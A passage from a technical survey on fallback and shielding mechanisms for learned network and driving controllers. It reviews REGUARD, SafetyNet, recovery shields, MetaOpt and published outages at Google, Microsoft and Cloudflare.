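Those guarantees hold only while their assumptions do, so operators also need test results. Researchers have tested protected controllers mainly in video streaming, congestion control, server load balancing and driving, and the protection usually prevented most of the harm the researchers could provoke. The protection's drawbacks varied much more. Some designs lost no measurable performance in ordinary conditions, while in one task the protection left the model with no influence.

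No one seems to have published a test in which a learned wide-area routing controller, such as DOTE or Teal, hands over to a fallback rule while it is running. CFR-RL includes a deterministic linear program, but that program sets routes in every interval, whether or not the model is doing well.

Two papers on load balancing in software-defined networks, where a central program controls the routers, come closer. *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) and *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* (2024) both put a safety block on top of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The block uses a control barrier function, a measure $h$ of how far the system is from its safety limit. A common form of the rule is

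$$h(x_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the system and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example network, $h$ could be the unused capacity on path 2. With $\eta=0.5$, each decision may use up at most half of what is left. If path 2 carries 3 of its 5 units, the next split may raise its load to 4 units, and the one after that to 4.5.

The block also works during training, so the controller can explore without breaking the limit. But the block relies on a prediction of the next load. If path 2 carries 3 units and C's traffic unexpectedly jumps by 3, the path overloads. The block is closer to a shield than to a fallback rule, because it adjusts individual decisions and has no separate controller to hand over to.

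### How REGUARD searches for failures

Hè and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of protected network controllers. Their tool, REGUARD, searches for conditions in which a learned controller fails, then derives rules that correct its behavior in those conditions. They applied it to Pensieve, which chooses video bitrates; Sage, which sets the sending rate of an internet connection; and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds.

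A search for the lowest possible performance tends to find dead connections, on which every controller fails. REGUARD therefore searches for high regret. A scenario $e$ is a sequence of conditions, such as the bandwidth at each step. If $J(\pi;e)$ is the total reward that controller $\pi$ earns in it, the regret is

$$R(e)=J(\pi^\star_e;e)-J(\pi;e),$$

where $\pi^\star_e$ is the best policy for that scenario in a chosen class.

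Finding the best policy for every scenario would take too long, so Hè and colleagues use a reference policy instead. For Sage, the reference is whichever of three standard congestion controllers (BBR, Cubic and NewReno) does best in that scenario. For Park, it is the best of three simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest. Every policy runs under the same conditions but with its own queues, so one policy's mistakes don't affect another's result.

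A second learned program chooses the conditions step by step, and its reward is the measured regret. Operators can restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss or limiting how fast bandwidth changes.

### How close is the search to the worst case?

Hè and colleagues prove a bound on the regret of the scenario $\tilde e$ that the search returns:

$$R(\tilde e)\;\ge\;\max_e R(e)-\varepsilon-\delta(e^\star).$$

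The solver's error, $\varepsilon$, is the highest measured regret of any scenario minus the measured regret of $\tilde e$. The reference's error, $\delta(e^\star)$, is how much worse the reference performs than the best policy in the true worst-case scenario, $e^\star$.

The proof takes three steps. The reference can't do better than the best policy, so measured regret never exceeds true regret. In the true worst case, measured regret is too low by at most $\delta(e^\star)$. The search comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest measured regret, which is at least as high as the measured regret in the true worst case.

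In the example network, suppose C can send up to 5 units, and define regret as the controller's maximum link utilization (MLU) minus the reference's. The trained split's true worst-case regret is 0.6, which occurs, for example, when C sends 4.5 units. At that load the split's MLU is 1.5 and the optimal MLU is 0.9.

Suppose the search uses shortest-path routing as its reference and stops at 3 units. The measured regret there is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and the highest the search could have found is 0.6, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. Shortest-path routing is optimal at 4.5 units, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound then guarantees a true regret of at least 0.3 at 3 units, where the true regret is 0.4.

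The search is useful only with a good reference. If the only reference is an even split of A's traffic, the search finds no regret, because the even split does worse than the trained split whatever C sends. At 4.5 units, the even split's MLU is 1.8, which makes $\delta$ 0.9. The bound is then below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Nobody knows either error for real controllers. Hè and colleagues state the bound conditionally and don't claim that their search algorithm reaches any particular $\varepsilon$. The regret the search finds is still a lower limit on the worst-case regret, but an operator can't assume the two are close.

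### What the search found

The table shows the average gap between each controller and its reference in normal conditions, in the hardest scenarios found by any competing search method, and in REGUARD's scenarios.

| Controller | Normal conditions | Best competing search | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (logarithmic score) | 1.09 | 4.00 (random search) | 4.84 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% (random search) | 63.8% |
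| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% (an earlier method by Gilad and others) | 43.5% |

Hè and colleagues summarize these results as a performance loss of 43 to 64 percent for the three controllers, but that range fits only Park and Sage. Pensieve's gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each whole point is a factor of ten, and the results include no percentage equivalent.

The abstract and introduction also differ on how REGUARD compares with other search methods. The abstract reports gaps 57 percent to 6 times larger than those from the strongest competitors, while the introduction reports gaps up to 7 times larger. The detailed figures give ratios of about 1.6 for Sage, 6.2 for Park and 7 for Pensieve, so the abstract's upper figure leaves out Pensieve's result.

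In the introduction to an older version of their paper, Hè and colleagues claim that REGUARD finds gaps "orders of magnitude larger" than those found by three purpose-built tools. This is correct for Pensieve on the original scale, where REGUARD's gap is more than 3,000 times the largest gap any of the three found. But plain random search also beat all three by a wide margin on Pensieve, and REGUARD's gap is 7 times the one random search found.

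In one scenario, a link's bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second. Sage cut its limit on data in transit from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier level, while BBR returned to half of its own within 50 milliseconds. In another scenario, with plenty of bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 percent below BBR's.

Park sent 76 percent of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 percent on normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle 98 percent of the time. A simple rule would have avoided this, so it is the kind of failure the regret measure is meant to find.

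Pensieve chose bitrates that were too high for slow connections, but some of its regret has little practical meaning. In the largest mismatch, the connection carried 1 kilobit per second, and Pensieve chose a bitrate of 4,300 kilobits per second while the reference chose 300. At that connection speed, one second of video takes 72 minutes to download at the higher bitrate and five minutes at the lower one, so the video would have been unwatchable at either.

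Pensieve's reference, also not a hand-written rule, tries every combination of bitrates for the next few pieces of video, using the bandwidth those pieces will actually get. No real controller has that information in advance, so part of the gap between Pensieve and this reference is unavoidable.

### How the corrections work

To turn these failures into rules, Hè and colleagues compare the controller's decisions with the reference's, step by step. They label a state risky if the scenario's regret exceeds a threshold and the reference does better from that state. The label also records whether the controller should have been more cautious or more aggressive. If that is unclear, they label the state as one where the controller should be left alone.

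A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that match the labels. Each condition compares a measurement with its range on normal traffic. One rule for Sage applies when packet loss is in its top 5 percent, delay is in its lowest quarter and the recent delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. Low delay suggests the link isn't congested, so the rule raises Sage's sending rate.

The model is in control by default, and its output usually still affects the decision when a rule matches. Sage's output moves by one fixed step. Pensieve and Park use the model's highest-ranked option from a restricted list of bitrates or servers. The standard controllers used as references don't run during operation.

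This gives REGUARD's rules less control over routing than a full fallback would have. Suppose a similar rule for the example network moved 1 unit of A's traffic off path 2 whenever C was sending a lot. When C sends 3 units, the correction lowers the trained split's MLU from 1.2 to 1.0, but when C sends 5, path 2 still carries 7 units, 40 percent over its capacity. A restricted list of splits would be safer, if the operator could work out which splits to allow.

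### How much the corrections helped

The first results column below shows how much of the gap one round of rules removed in scenarios that came from the same search but weren't used to train the rules. The second shows the change in normal conditions. For the last two columns, Hè and colleagues searched again, this time for failures of the protected controller.

| Controller | Gap removed by first rules | Change in gap, normal traces | Average gap found after one round | After three rounds |
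|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (logarithmic score) | 85% | −19% | 1.93, from 4.84 | 1.24 |
| Sage | 80% | −33% | 15.3%, from 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 79% | −36% | 6.2%, from 33.5% | 2.4% |

The new searches are the stricter test because they look for failures that the rules don't cover. They still found smaller gaps each time for Sage and Park, and almost no change for Pensieve after the second round. All three controllers ended above their gaps in normal conditions. (Park starts at 33.5 percent in this experiment and at 43.5 percent in the earlier one.)

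The rules caused no average loss on normal traces, but their benefit was small in absolute terms because the gaps were already small. A one-third reduction takes Sage's gap from about 1.7 to 1.1 percent.

Retraining on difficult scenarios was a worse remedy. It raised the gap on normal traces by up to 24 percent for Pensieve and 81 percent for Park, and about fifteenfold for Sage. All of a neural network's decisions depend on the same weights, so changing them to fix one failure can worsen decisions that were already good, whereas a threshold rule leaves the network's decision unchanged when its condition isn't met.

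That is also its weakness, since a failure the search never found may match no rule. The rules removed 90 percent or more of Sage's gap in scenarios from two other search methods. In scenarios from a third tool, Indago, they removed only 22 percent of Pensieve's gap and 36 percent of Park's. For Pensieve, those scenarios were hardly worse than normal traffic, so the rules had less to correct. Even so, the protection varied with the kind of difficulty.

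The rules are fast enough for live use. Sage has to make a decision every 10 milliseconds, and each decision took about 41 percent of that time without the rules and up to 50 percent with them.

### Protecting a controller that is still learning

All three controllers had finished training before these tests. A controller that keeps learning on a live system needs protection even more, because it has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. For load balancing, Hongzi Mao and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a simple policy known to be safe take over from such a controller when queues grow too long.

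*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) extends the idea to workloads that change over time. In one example, request hedging, a system sends a second copy of a request if the first takes too long, and the controller chooses how long to wait. A short wait can speed up slow requests under one workload, but the extra copies cause congestion under another. Without protection, the delay of the slowest requests can grow without limit while the controller learns.

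The design has three parts, which an engineer defines for each system. A safety monitor checks for a dangerous condition. A default policy, usually the method already in use, takes over when the monitor detects one and returns control to the model once the system is back in a safe region. An environment detector identifies the current workload, so the controller has to explore each kind of workload only once.

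The default policy's authority therefore depends on whether it can clear the backlog under the current workload, not on how well the model has learned. A routing fallback would have to meet the same condition, and shortest-path routing doesn't when A sends 12 units.

Orca also runs a conventional congestion controller, TCP Cubic, at all times. But the roles are reversed, because Cubic computes an initial limit and a neural network sets the final one by multiplying it by a learned factor. Small measurement errors could therefore leave much of a link unused in Yang and colleagues' tests. A conventional controller gives little protection unless it can override the model.

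### A driving planner with a rule-based layer

Tests on vehicles provide clearer evidence about a fallback with full authority. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving and put a rule-based layer between it and the car. The network proposes a path for the next few seconds. The layer checks whether the car can physically follow the path, and whether the path obeys traffic rules or comes too close to where other road users will probably be.

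If the path fails a check, the layer generates simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and chooses the remaining one closest to the network's proposal.

Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on recorded traffic. The figures are events per 1,000 miles.

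| Event | Planner alone | With rule-based layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving too slowly | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The layer also kept collisions close to zero when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving and was much worse on its own. Advisory designs are meant to contain a weak controller in this way.

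Collisions still occurred about once every 217 miles. In one failure, the network's last acceptable path had brought the car near the center line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about distance from the line, and by then the fallback couldn't provide a comfortable gap. Choosing the alternative closest to the model's proposal can cause a similar problem in routing, because moving only the excess traffic off a path leaves that path completely full.

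Vitelli and colleagues drove just over 150 miles on the streets of San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about an even chance of covering 150 miles without a collision. The road test therefore shows that the system works in real traffic, but it is too short to confirm the collision rate.

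The comparison also leaves out the rule-based layer driving on its own, so it doesn't show how much the neural network adds to the simple maneuvers.

### When the fallback does nearly all the work

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) shows how large the trade-off for safety can be. The design resembles Simplex, with a learned controller and a simple backup, but the shield has to learn the physics of the system. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of likely outcomes with each prediction, and the range is wider where they have less data.

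An engineer supplies the backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the model acted once and the backup then took over. It allows the action if the predicted range of states stays within the safety limits and ends inside the backup's region. Otherwise, the backup acts.

Each allowed action carries a small risk, and the risks add up. If each step has at most a 0.01 percent chance of leading to a failure, the total over 1,000 steps is at most 10 percent, so the guarantee is at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding failure. The guarantee also requires the learned ranges to be accurate. Early in training they weren't, and some violations occurred. By the end of training, Goodall measured no violations in any of the ten simulated tasks.

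In one task, a controller balances a pole on a cart and earns its reward by moving at a set speed. The shielded controller's average return was 30.7. Two older shields, which were given the exact physics, reached 43.2 and 65.1. Two less strict methods, which limit only the average number of violations, reached 152 and 171, but their safety probabilities were 98 and 81 percent. With only five runs of each method, the differences among the shields may be due to chance, but the gap between the shields and the less strict methods is too large to be chance. The shield probably allowed little movement because the backup is designed to hold the cart near one point.

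Strict protection doesn't always lower the reward so much. When the reward was just for keeping the pole upright, the shielded controller earned the maximum of 200. In a task where a weak car has to climb a hill without hitting a wall behind it, it earned 91.3, more than either of the less strict methods.

In a test on a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the backup controlled the robot throughout. The robot earned 1,000 points, the full reward for staying upright, while a less strict method earned 1,005. The strong safety and return results came from the backup, so they don't show how well the learned controller performs. Goodall concludes that performance depends heavily on the quality of the backup and the size of the region in which engineers can verify it.

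The same thing happens in routing when a shield has to allow for every possible surge from C. Researchers should therefore report how often the fallback acts along with their test results, as Vitelli and colleagues do.

### A cautious trigger on an unfamiliar runway

How often a fallback acts also depends on its trigger. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They worked out which combinations of position, heading and lighting would eventually lead the controller to steer the aircraft off the runway, then trained a second neural network to recognize camera images from those situations. A fallback controller takes over when the second network recognizes such an image.

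This trigger predicts failures of the whole system rather than errors in reading the image. In some positions, the steering software estimated the aircraft's location wrongly but still kept it on the runway, so a trigger based on such errors would have raised needless alarms.

Chakraborty and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the detector should catch at least 99.5 percent of dangerous images. They scored a separate set of images known to be dangerous and chose the score that 99.5 percent of them exceeded. The guarantee holds only for images from the same conditions as that set.

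With a cautious threshold, the detector caught 99.9 percent of dangerous images in clear weather on a runway absent from the training data. But it classified only 72.3 percent of all images correctly, and more than a quarter set off a false alarm. With a less cautious threshold, it caught 99.4 percent of dangerous images and classified 84.8 percent of all images correctly. The cautious threshold thus caught half a percentage point more of the dangerous images but made nearly twice as many errors overall. At another new runway, it caught only 98.1 percent of dangerous images in clear weather, below its target.

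### The tests side by side

The table gathers the tests with measured results, including Rotman and colleagues' comparison of triggers for Pensieve.

| Test | What takes over | Trigger | Ordinary conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hè and colleagues: video, congestion control, server load balancing | A limited correction to the model's decision | Threshold rules learned from failures | Gap to reference 19 to 36% smaller | Gap 79 to 85% smaller after one round |
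| Rotman and colleagues: video | A buffer-based rule | Unfamiliar inputs, or disagreement among models | Worse than the model alone, better than the rule alone | Higher minimum, mean and median scores |
| Vitelli and colleagues: driving | The closest simple maneuver that passes the checks | Physical, legal and collision checks | Slow driving 29.5% more frequent | Collisions 95% less frequent |
| Goodall: simulated control | A linear backup controller | Predicted inability to recover | From no loss to a return of 30.7, against 152 and 171 for less strict methods | No violations measured after training |
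| Chakraborty and colleagues: simulated taxiing | A fallback controller | A learned failure detector | False alarms on over a quarter of images at one new runway | 99.9% of dangerous images caught there |

The percentages can't be used to rank the designs because Hè and colleagues measure the gap to a reference in scenarios chosen to be as bad as possible, while Vitelli and colleagues count events in recorded traffic. Vitelli and colleagues' simulations don't separate ordinary conditions from bad ones, so both figures in their row come from the same miles.

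Of these two designs, the one meant to protect against more failures also reduced performance more in ordinary conditions. Hè and colleagues' rules come from specific past failures and did not reduce performance on average. They give some protection against failures that the search didn't find, but no guarantee. Goodall's shield blocks any action from which the system might not recover, and it greatly reduced performance in some tasks. It is designed to cover failures that a search would miss, as long as its model of the system is accurate.

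### What carries over to routing

REGUARD's search method should transfer well to routing. A scenario would be a sequence of demand matrices, link failures and capacity changes, and a linear program could calculate the lowest possible MLU for each interval. That would remove the error in the reference, which is unknown for Sage and Park. But the linear program would be given each demand matrix in advance, so, as with Pensieve's reference, the measured regret would include some that no real controller could avoid. Also comparing the controller with shortest-path routing would show which of its failures a simple fallback would have prevented.

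The size of a fallback's benefit differs between networks because it depends on how much more the model's performance drops in bad conditions than the fallback's. In the example network, falling back to the shortest path prevents an overload when C starts sending 3 units, but causes one when A's traffic rises to 12. An average over such cases would mostly reflect how often each case occurs.

A routing controller may also be corrected more slowly than Sage. Rules like REGUARD's react to the latest measurements, so they can correct Sage within about 10 milliseconds of the first bad measurement. A routing controller that updates every five minutes could leave a link overloaded for that long before any rule applied.

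The driving results depend on the car nearly always being able to slow down or stop safely. A network has no equivalent safe state, so a 95 percent reduction in collisions is weak evidence of how many overloads a routing fallback would prevent.

The fallbacks in these tests also each protected one vehicle, one connection or one group of servers at a time. A wide-area fallback would change the routes of many sites at once, and none of the tests measured how such a change affects traffic already in the network.

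## What goes wrong when a network falls back?

Operators of large networks have been falling back to simpler routing for more than a decade, and several have published what happened. Google and Microsoft ran conventional routing software, and the only learned model in these reports, at Cloudflare, detected automated visitors rather than choosing routes. The evidence still applies to learned routing, because once traffic is on shortest paths, it doesn't matter what kind of controller chose the earlier routes.

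### How bad can a simple rule be?

Microsoft speeds up its traffic engineering with a hand-written rule called demand pinning. The rule sends every demand at or below a threshold over its shortest path, then uses an optimizer to route the larger demands over the remaining capacity. It treats small demands the way a shortest-path fallback would treat all demands, although it isn't itself a fallback.

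*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five sites. Links of capacity 100 run from site 1 to site 2 and from site 2 to site 3. A detour from site 1 to site 3, through sites 4 and 5, has capacity 50. Site 1 has 100 units to send to site 2 and 50 to send to site 3, and site 2 has 100 units to send to site 3. With a threshold of 50, the rule pins the 50-unit demand to the route through site 2, where it uses half the capacity of each link. The network then delivers only 150 of the 250 units, though it could have delivered all of them by sending the 50-unit demand over the detour.

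Their tool, MetaOpt, searches for such cases automatically. It looks for the demand matrix $D$ that maximizes

$$\mathrm{OPT}(D)-H(D),$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}(D)$ is the most traffic any routing could deliver and $H(D)$ is what the rule delivers. Both are solutions of optimization problems, and ordinary solvers don't accept one optimization problem nested inside another. $\mathrm{OPT}$ needs no special treatment, because the search already tries to make it as large as possible. $H$ does, because a solver that wants a small $H$ could route the large demands badly, which the real rule would never do. MetaOpt prevents this by adding constraints that only the rule's true solution satisfies.

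Two shortcuts make the search practical on large networks. On small networks, the worst demands for the pinning rule were always either zero, exactly at the threshold, or at the maximum, so MetaOpt can limit its search to those values. It can also divide a network into clusters, search within each one, and then add demands between pairs of clusters.

The table shows the largest shortfalls MetaOpt found, as a percentage of the network's total link capacity. The last column is for POP, another hand-written method that divides the demands into random groups, gives each group an equal share of every link and solves the groups separately.

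| Network | Nodes | Demand pinning | POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAN (a published Microsoft layout) | 8 | 2.3% | 22.1% |
| Abilene (10-node version) | 10 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| B4 (a published Google layout) | 12 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.8% |

Namyar and colleagues also describe the largest figure in the table as about a third less traffic than the optimum, but the table gives the shortfall as a share of total link capacity. In the five-site example, the missing 100 units are 29 percent of link capacity but 40 percent of the traffic that the best routes would deliver. The share of traffic can't be smaller than the share of capacity, because a network can't deliver more than its total link capacity.

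In real networks, few pairs of sites exchange traffic, and the large demands are mostly between nearby sites. Restricting the search to demands like these reduced the gap on Cogentco only from 33.9 to 33.4 percent. Like any such search, MetaOpt gives a lower bound on the worst case and doesn't estimate how often bad demands occur.

The worst inputs for demand pinning had many demands between distant sites, each just below the threshold. Each one used capacity on many links that could have served several demands between closer sites. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the rule to pin a demand only when its sites are also close together. With a limit of four hops and a threshold of 1 percent of average link capacity, the gap was 12.5 times smaller.

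Running demand pinning and POP in parallel and keeping the better result improved the gap on Cogentco by only 6 percent. The two methods seemed to fail on different inputs, but MetaOpt found demand matrices that combined both weaknesses. An advisory design that keeps the better of the model's routes and the fallback's could fail in the same way. To find out, an operator would have to search for traffic on which both perform badly.

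### Loops and overloads during the change

Even a good fallback can cause routing loops while it takes over, because routers don't all update at the same moment. Suppose router X sends traffic for site B to router Y, which has a direct link to B. Under the fallback, X will use its own direct link to B, and Y will send its traffic for B to X. If Y updates first, packets for B go back and forth between the two routers until X updates or the packets reach their hop limit. If X updates first, there is no loop.

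Networks that use tunnels largely avoid this problem. A packet that enters a tunnel carries a label for the whole path, so it stays on that path even if the routes change before it arrives. Microsoft's controllers also build all the new tunnels before moving traffic onto them, and remove the old ones last.

Tunnels don't prevent temporary overloads. Suppose two links can each carry 10 units, each carries one demand of 9 units, and the new routes swap the two demands. Both arrangements leave each link 10 percent free, but if one demand moves before the other, a link briefly has to carry 18 units.

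The solution is to move a little at a time. If each demand moves 1 unit per step, the worst that can happen is that one demand's unit arrives before the other's leaves, which puts exactly 10 units on a link. The swap then takes nine steps. Chi-Yao Hong and colleagues, who described Microsoft's SWAN traffic-engineering system in 2013, gave a general limit of this kind. If the old and new routes both leave a fraction $s$ of every link free, a change without congestion needs at most

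$$\left\lceil \frac1s\right\rceil-1$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The limit follows from dividing the change into $k$ equal steps. Old and new routes each fill at most $1-s$ of a link. During any one step, the worst overlap adds a $k$-th of the new traffic before the corresponding old traffic has left, so the link is at most

$$(1-s)\left(1+\frac1k\right)$$

full. This is no more than 1 when $k$ is at least $1/s-1$. With 10 percent free, nine steps are enough, and with 50 percent free, one is enough.

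A fallback often can't meet these conditions. The limit assumes that demand stays constant during the change and that the fallback's own routes leave the same spare capacity. When A sends 12 units in the example network, shortest-path routing overloads path 1 however gradually the traffic moves there. The steps also take time. Nine steps of 20 seconds each would take three minutes, and some traffic would still be using the routes the operator wanted to abandon during that time.

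Finally, something has to coordinate the steps of the fallback. A working controller can do this when a trigger rejects the model's proposal, but if the controller has crashed or deleted its routes, the routers fall back on their own at about the same time.

### Why alternating controllers can be unstable

A system that switches repeatedly between two controllers can be unstable even when each would be stable on its own. Suppose a network has one unit of delayed traffic waiting in the south. The northern controller clears traffic waiting in the north and moves the southern backlog there, but the backlog doubles on the way because senders treat delayed packets as lost and retransmit them. The southern controller clears the south and moves the northern backlog there, doubling it in the same way. Either controller alone would clear the backlog in its second step, but if the network alternates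 between them at every step, the backlog keeps doubling.

| Interval | Northern controller throughout | Alternating, northern first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 unit in the south | 1 unit in the south |
| 1 | 2 units in the north | 2 units in the north |
| 2 | None | 4 units in the south |
| 3 | None | 8 units in the north |

Either controller alone would clear the backlog within two intervals. Alternating between them doubles the backlog every time, because each controller moves the traffic and then loses control before finishing. Proving that the model and the fallback are each stable therefore doesn't prove that a system that switches between them is stable.

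Control engineers usually respond by setting a minimum dwell time, the time a controller must stay in charge before another switch. Two intervals would be enough here. Returning to the model slowly, which protects against repeated false alarms, also provides a dwell time, although the length needed depends on both controllers.

### Google's big red button

Google's B4 network, which joins its data centers, is a well-known example of a routing fallback that worked, though it backed up a conventional controller, not a learned one. Google first ran the network on standard routing protocols, then added central traffic engineering as a separate service. Jain, Kumar and colleagues report in *B4* that the switches gave the engineered routes a higher priority and kept the shortest-path routes underneath. Engineers could therefore disable traffic engineering with a "big red button", and traffic would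 follow the shortest paths.

Jain and colleagues called this mechanism invaluable in 2013, after three years of operation. Operators still use the design. *Software Defined Backbone* (2025), a slide deck about an operator's network, lists both a fallback to shortest paths and a big red button.

Traffic engineering also makes overload more likely after a fallback, because it lets an operator carry more traffic on the same links. B4's links averaged 70 percent utilization, compared with 30 to 40 percent in typical wide-area networks. In the example network, the trained split can carry up to 15 units from A when C sends nothing, but shortest-path routing overloads path 1 above 10 units. If the operator lets traffic grow to 15 units because the trained split can carry it, the fallback will load path 1 to 50 percent above its capacity.

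Google had some protection against this. Most of B4's traffic came from copying large data sets between sites, which can wait, and Google could limit how fast its own servers sent data. An internet provider usually can't slow its customers down in this way.

### Microsoft's fallback and two wrong link weights

Microsoft's SWAN also kept shortest paths beneath its engineered routes and used a conventional optimizer. *Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD* (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes an outage in which three independent faults combined.

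First, a partly failed web request triggered a bug that made the controller remove all its routes from the network's routers. Traffic across the whole network moved to shortest paths at once. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this fallback acceptable for a small part of the network but not for all of it.

Two links also had incorrect weights. The errors had done no harm while the controller's routes were in place, but they now put both links on many shortest paths, and the links received more traffic than they could carry.

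An automatic recovery process could have restored the engineered routes within three minutes. But a second bug in the controller misidentified the recovering routers as under maintenance, so the controller held back their routes. During the delay, some of Microsoft's own programs responded by raising the priority of their traffic, which made the congestion worse. Krishnaswamy and colleagues don't give the outage's total duration.

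The fallback took over, but it contained an error that nobody could notice while the fallback was idle. Demand also changed in response to the congestion, an effect that tests on recorded traffic leave out.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues later estimated how much traffic a network-wide fallback would lose even without these extra faults. They simulated Microsoft's network using its actual demands, layout and shortest-path routes from July 2021. If the controller withdrew all its routes, congestion alone, without loops or missing routes, would drop 9.5 percent of the most important traffic and 18.1 percent of the rest. Microsoft aims to deliver 99.999 percent of the bytes in its most important traffic, averaged over a day. The fallback would use up a whole day's allowance for loss in about nine seconds.

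Microsoft responded with BlastShield, which replaces the single controller with several that each manage one slice of the network. If one fails, only its slice falls back. In simulations with ten slices, the worst single failure lost 3.9 percent of the most important traffic and 5.7 percent of the rest. To prevent loops between slices, BlastShield rules out some paths, which raised the share of demand it could not serve in the worst case from 0.27 to 0.42 percent.

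Slicing makes each fallback smaller but doesn't improve the rule. It also introduced the disagreements between controllers that Devraj and colleagues later measured. Slicing should also work with learned controllers, but only if a single mistake doesn't make them all fail together. Copies of the same model would probably respond alike to a surge, so every slice might need its fallback at once.

### When "fail static" runs out

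Some networks keep their last routes when the controller disappears, which Google calls "fail static". The slides in *Software Defined Backbone* use the same term for falling back to shortest paths. Keeping the last routes avoids a sudden change in traffic, but it protects only against losing the controller. If a learned controller's last decision was the two-thirds split and C then starts sending, the frozen routes overload path 2 just as the model's would have.

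Freezing the routes also works only as long as the routers will keep running without a controller. On June 2, 2019, Google's network lost its control software, which was again conventional, in several places at once. Google Cloud (2019) traces the outage to two configuration errors and a bug in the program that prepares data centers for maintenance. The program was handling maintenance at one location but shut down control software at others too.

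| Time (US Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | The maintenance program starts shutting down network control software |
| 11:47 to 11:49 | Users start to notice |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and stop the maintenance program |
| 14:03 | A rebuilt configuration begins to roll out |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes |

The network first ran normally on its existing routes. Then routers withdrew the routes between the affected locations, and much of the network's capacity disappeared. Four cloud regions became unreachable, and packet loss in another reached 33 percent.

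Google says the fallback lasted "several minutes", but its timeline suggests a shorter period, since users noticed problems two to four minutes after the shutdown began. One part of the report lists 11:38, before the shutdown, as the start of the packet loss. Either way, the fallback was far too short to cover an outage that lasted up to 4 hours and 25 minutes.

Repairs took so long partly because they depended on the same network. The engineers' diagnostic tools competed for the remaining capacity, and some staff had to travel to secure sites built for such emergencies. The shutdown had also erased the control software's configuration, so engineers had to rebuild it.

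A separate safety mechanism caused further delay. Google's virtual private network service had entered a fail-safe state that protects existing connections from potentially incorrect changes. Engineers had to take the service out of that state by hand in three regions, and it didn't recover until 16:30.

Google said it would make fail static last longer and store the configuration so that it survives a shutdown. The second change alone should make recovery about ten times faster.

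### A bad input file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025, did involve machine learning. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites through proxies, programs that receive each visitor's request and pass it on. The proxies run a learned model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends its whole network a file listing the measurements the model uses, called features.

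At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that produces the file to return duplicate entries. The proxies normally used about 60 features and had a fixed limit of 200, which the new file exceeded. Cloudflare (2025) says the file had doubled in size, but doubling alone doesn't explain how 60 features became more than 200.

The newer proxies stopped with an error when they read the file, and visitors got error pages. The older proxies kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked ordinary visitors as bots. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away real people. Neither version had a useful fallback for a missing score.

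The failures began at about 11:20, but the system kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had received the change, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. At 13:05, they moved two affected services to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same fault but with milder effects.

At 14:24, Cloudflare stopped distributing new files and restored an old one by hand. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were normal at 17:06, almost six hours after the start. The recovery caused problems too, because a backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's control panel until about 15:30.

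In this outage, a simple deterministic check detected that the file was too large, but the code had no safe action to take when a file failed the check. The model didn't make a bad prediction. In a routing system, a rule that rejects invalid split ratios would need to keep the last valid ones or switch to the fallback. A check that instead crashed the program that installs routes would do more harm than many bad proposals.

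### Fallbacks that nobody has tried

Seventeen days later, a safety mechanism caused an outage at Cloudflare. Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed software vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned the tool off with a killswitch, which quickly disables individual rules across the whole network.

Cloudflare had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older proxies skipped the rule correctly, then failed when they tried to read its results. The 25-minute outage, which involved no learned component, affected customers who account for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) says the error had gone undetected for many years and that the engineers had followed their standard procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare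 outage* (2025) says the company was harmed by a system meant to improve reliability.

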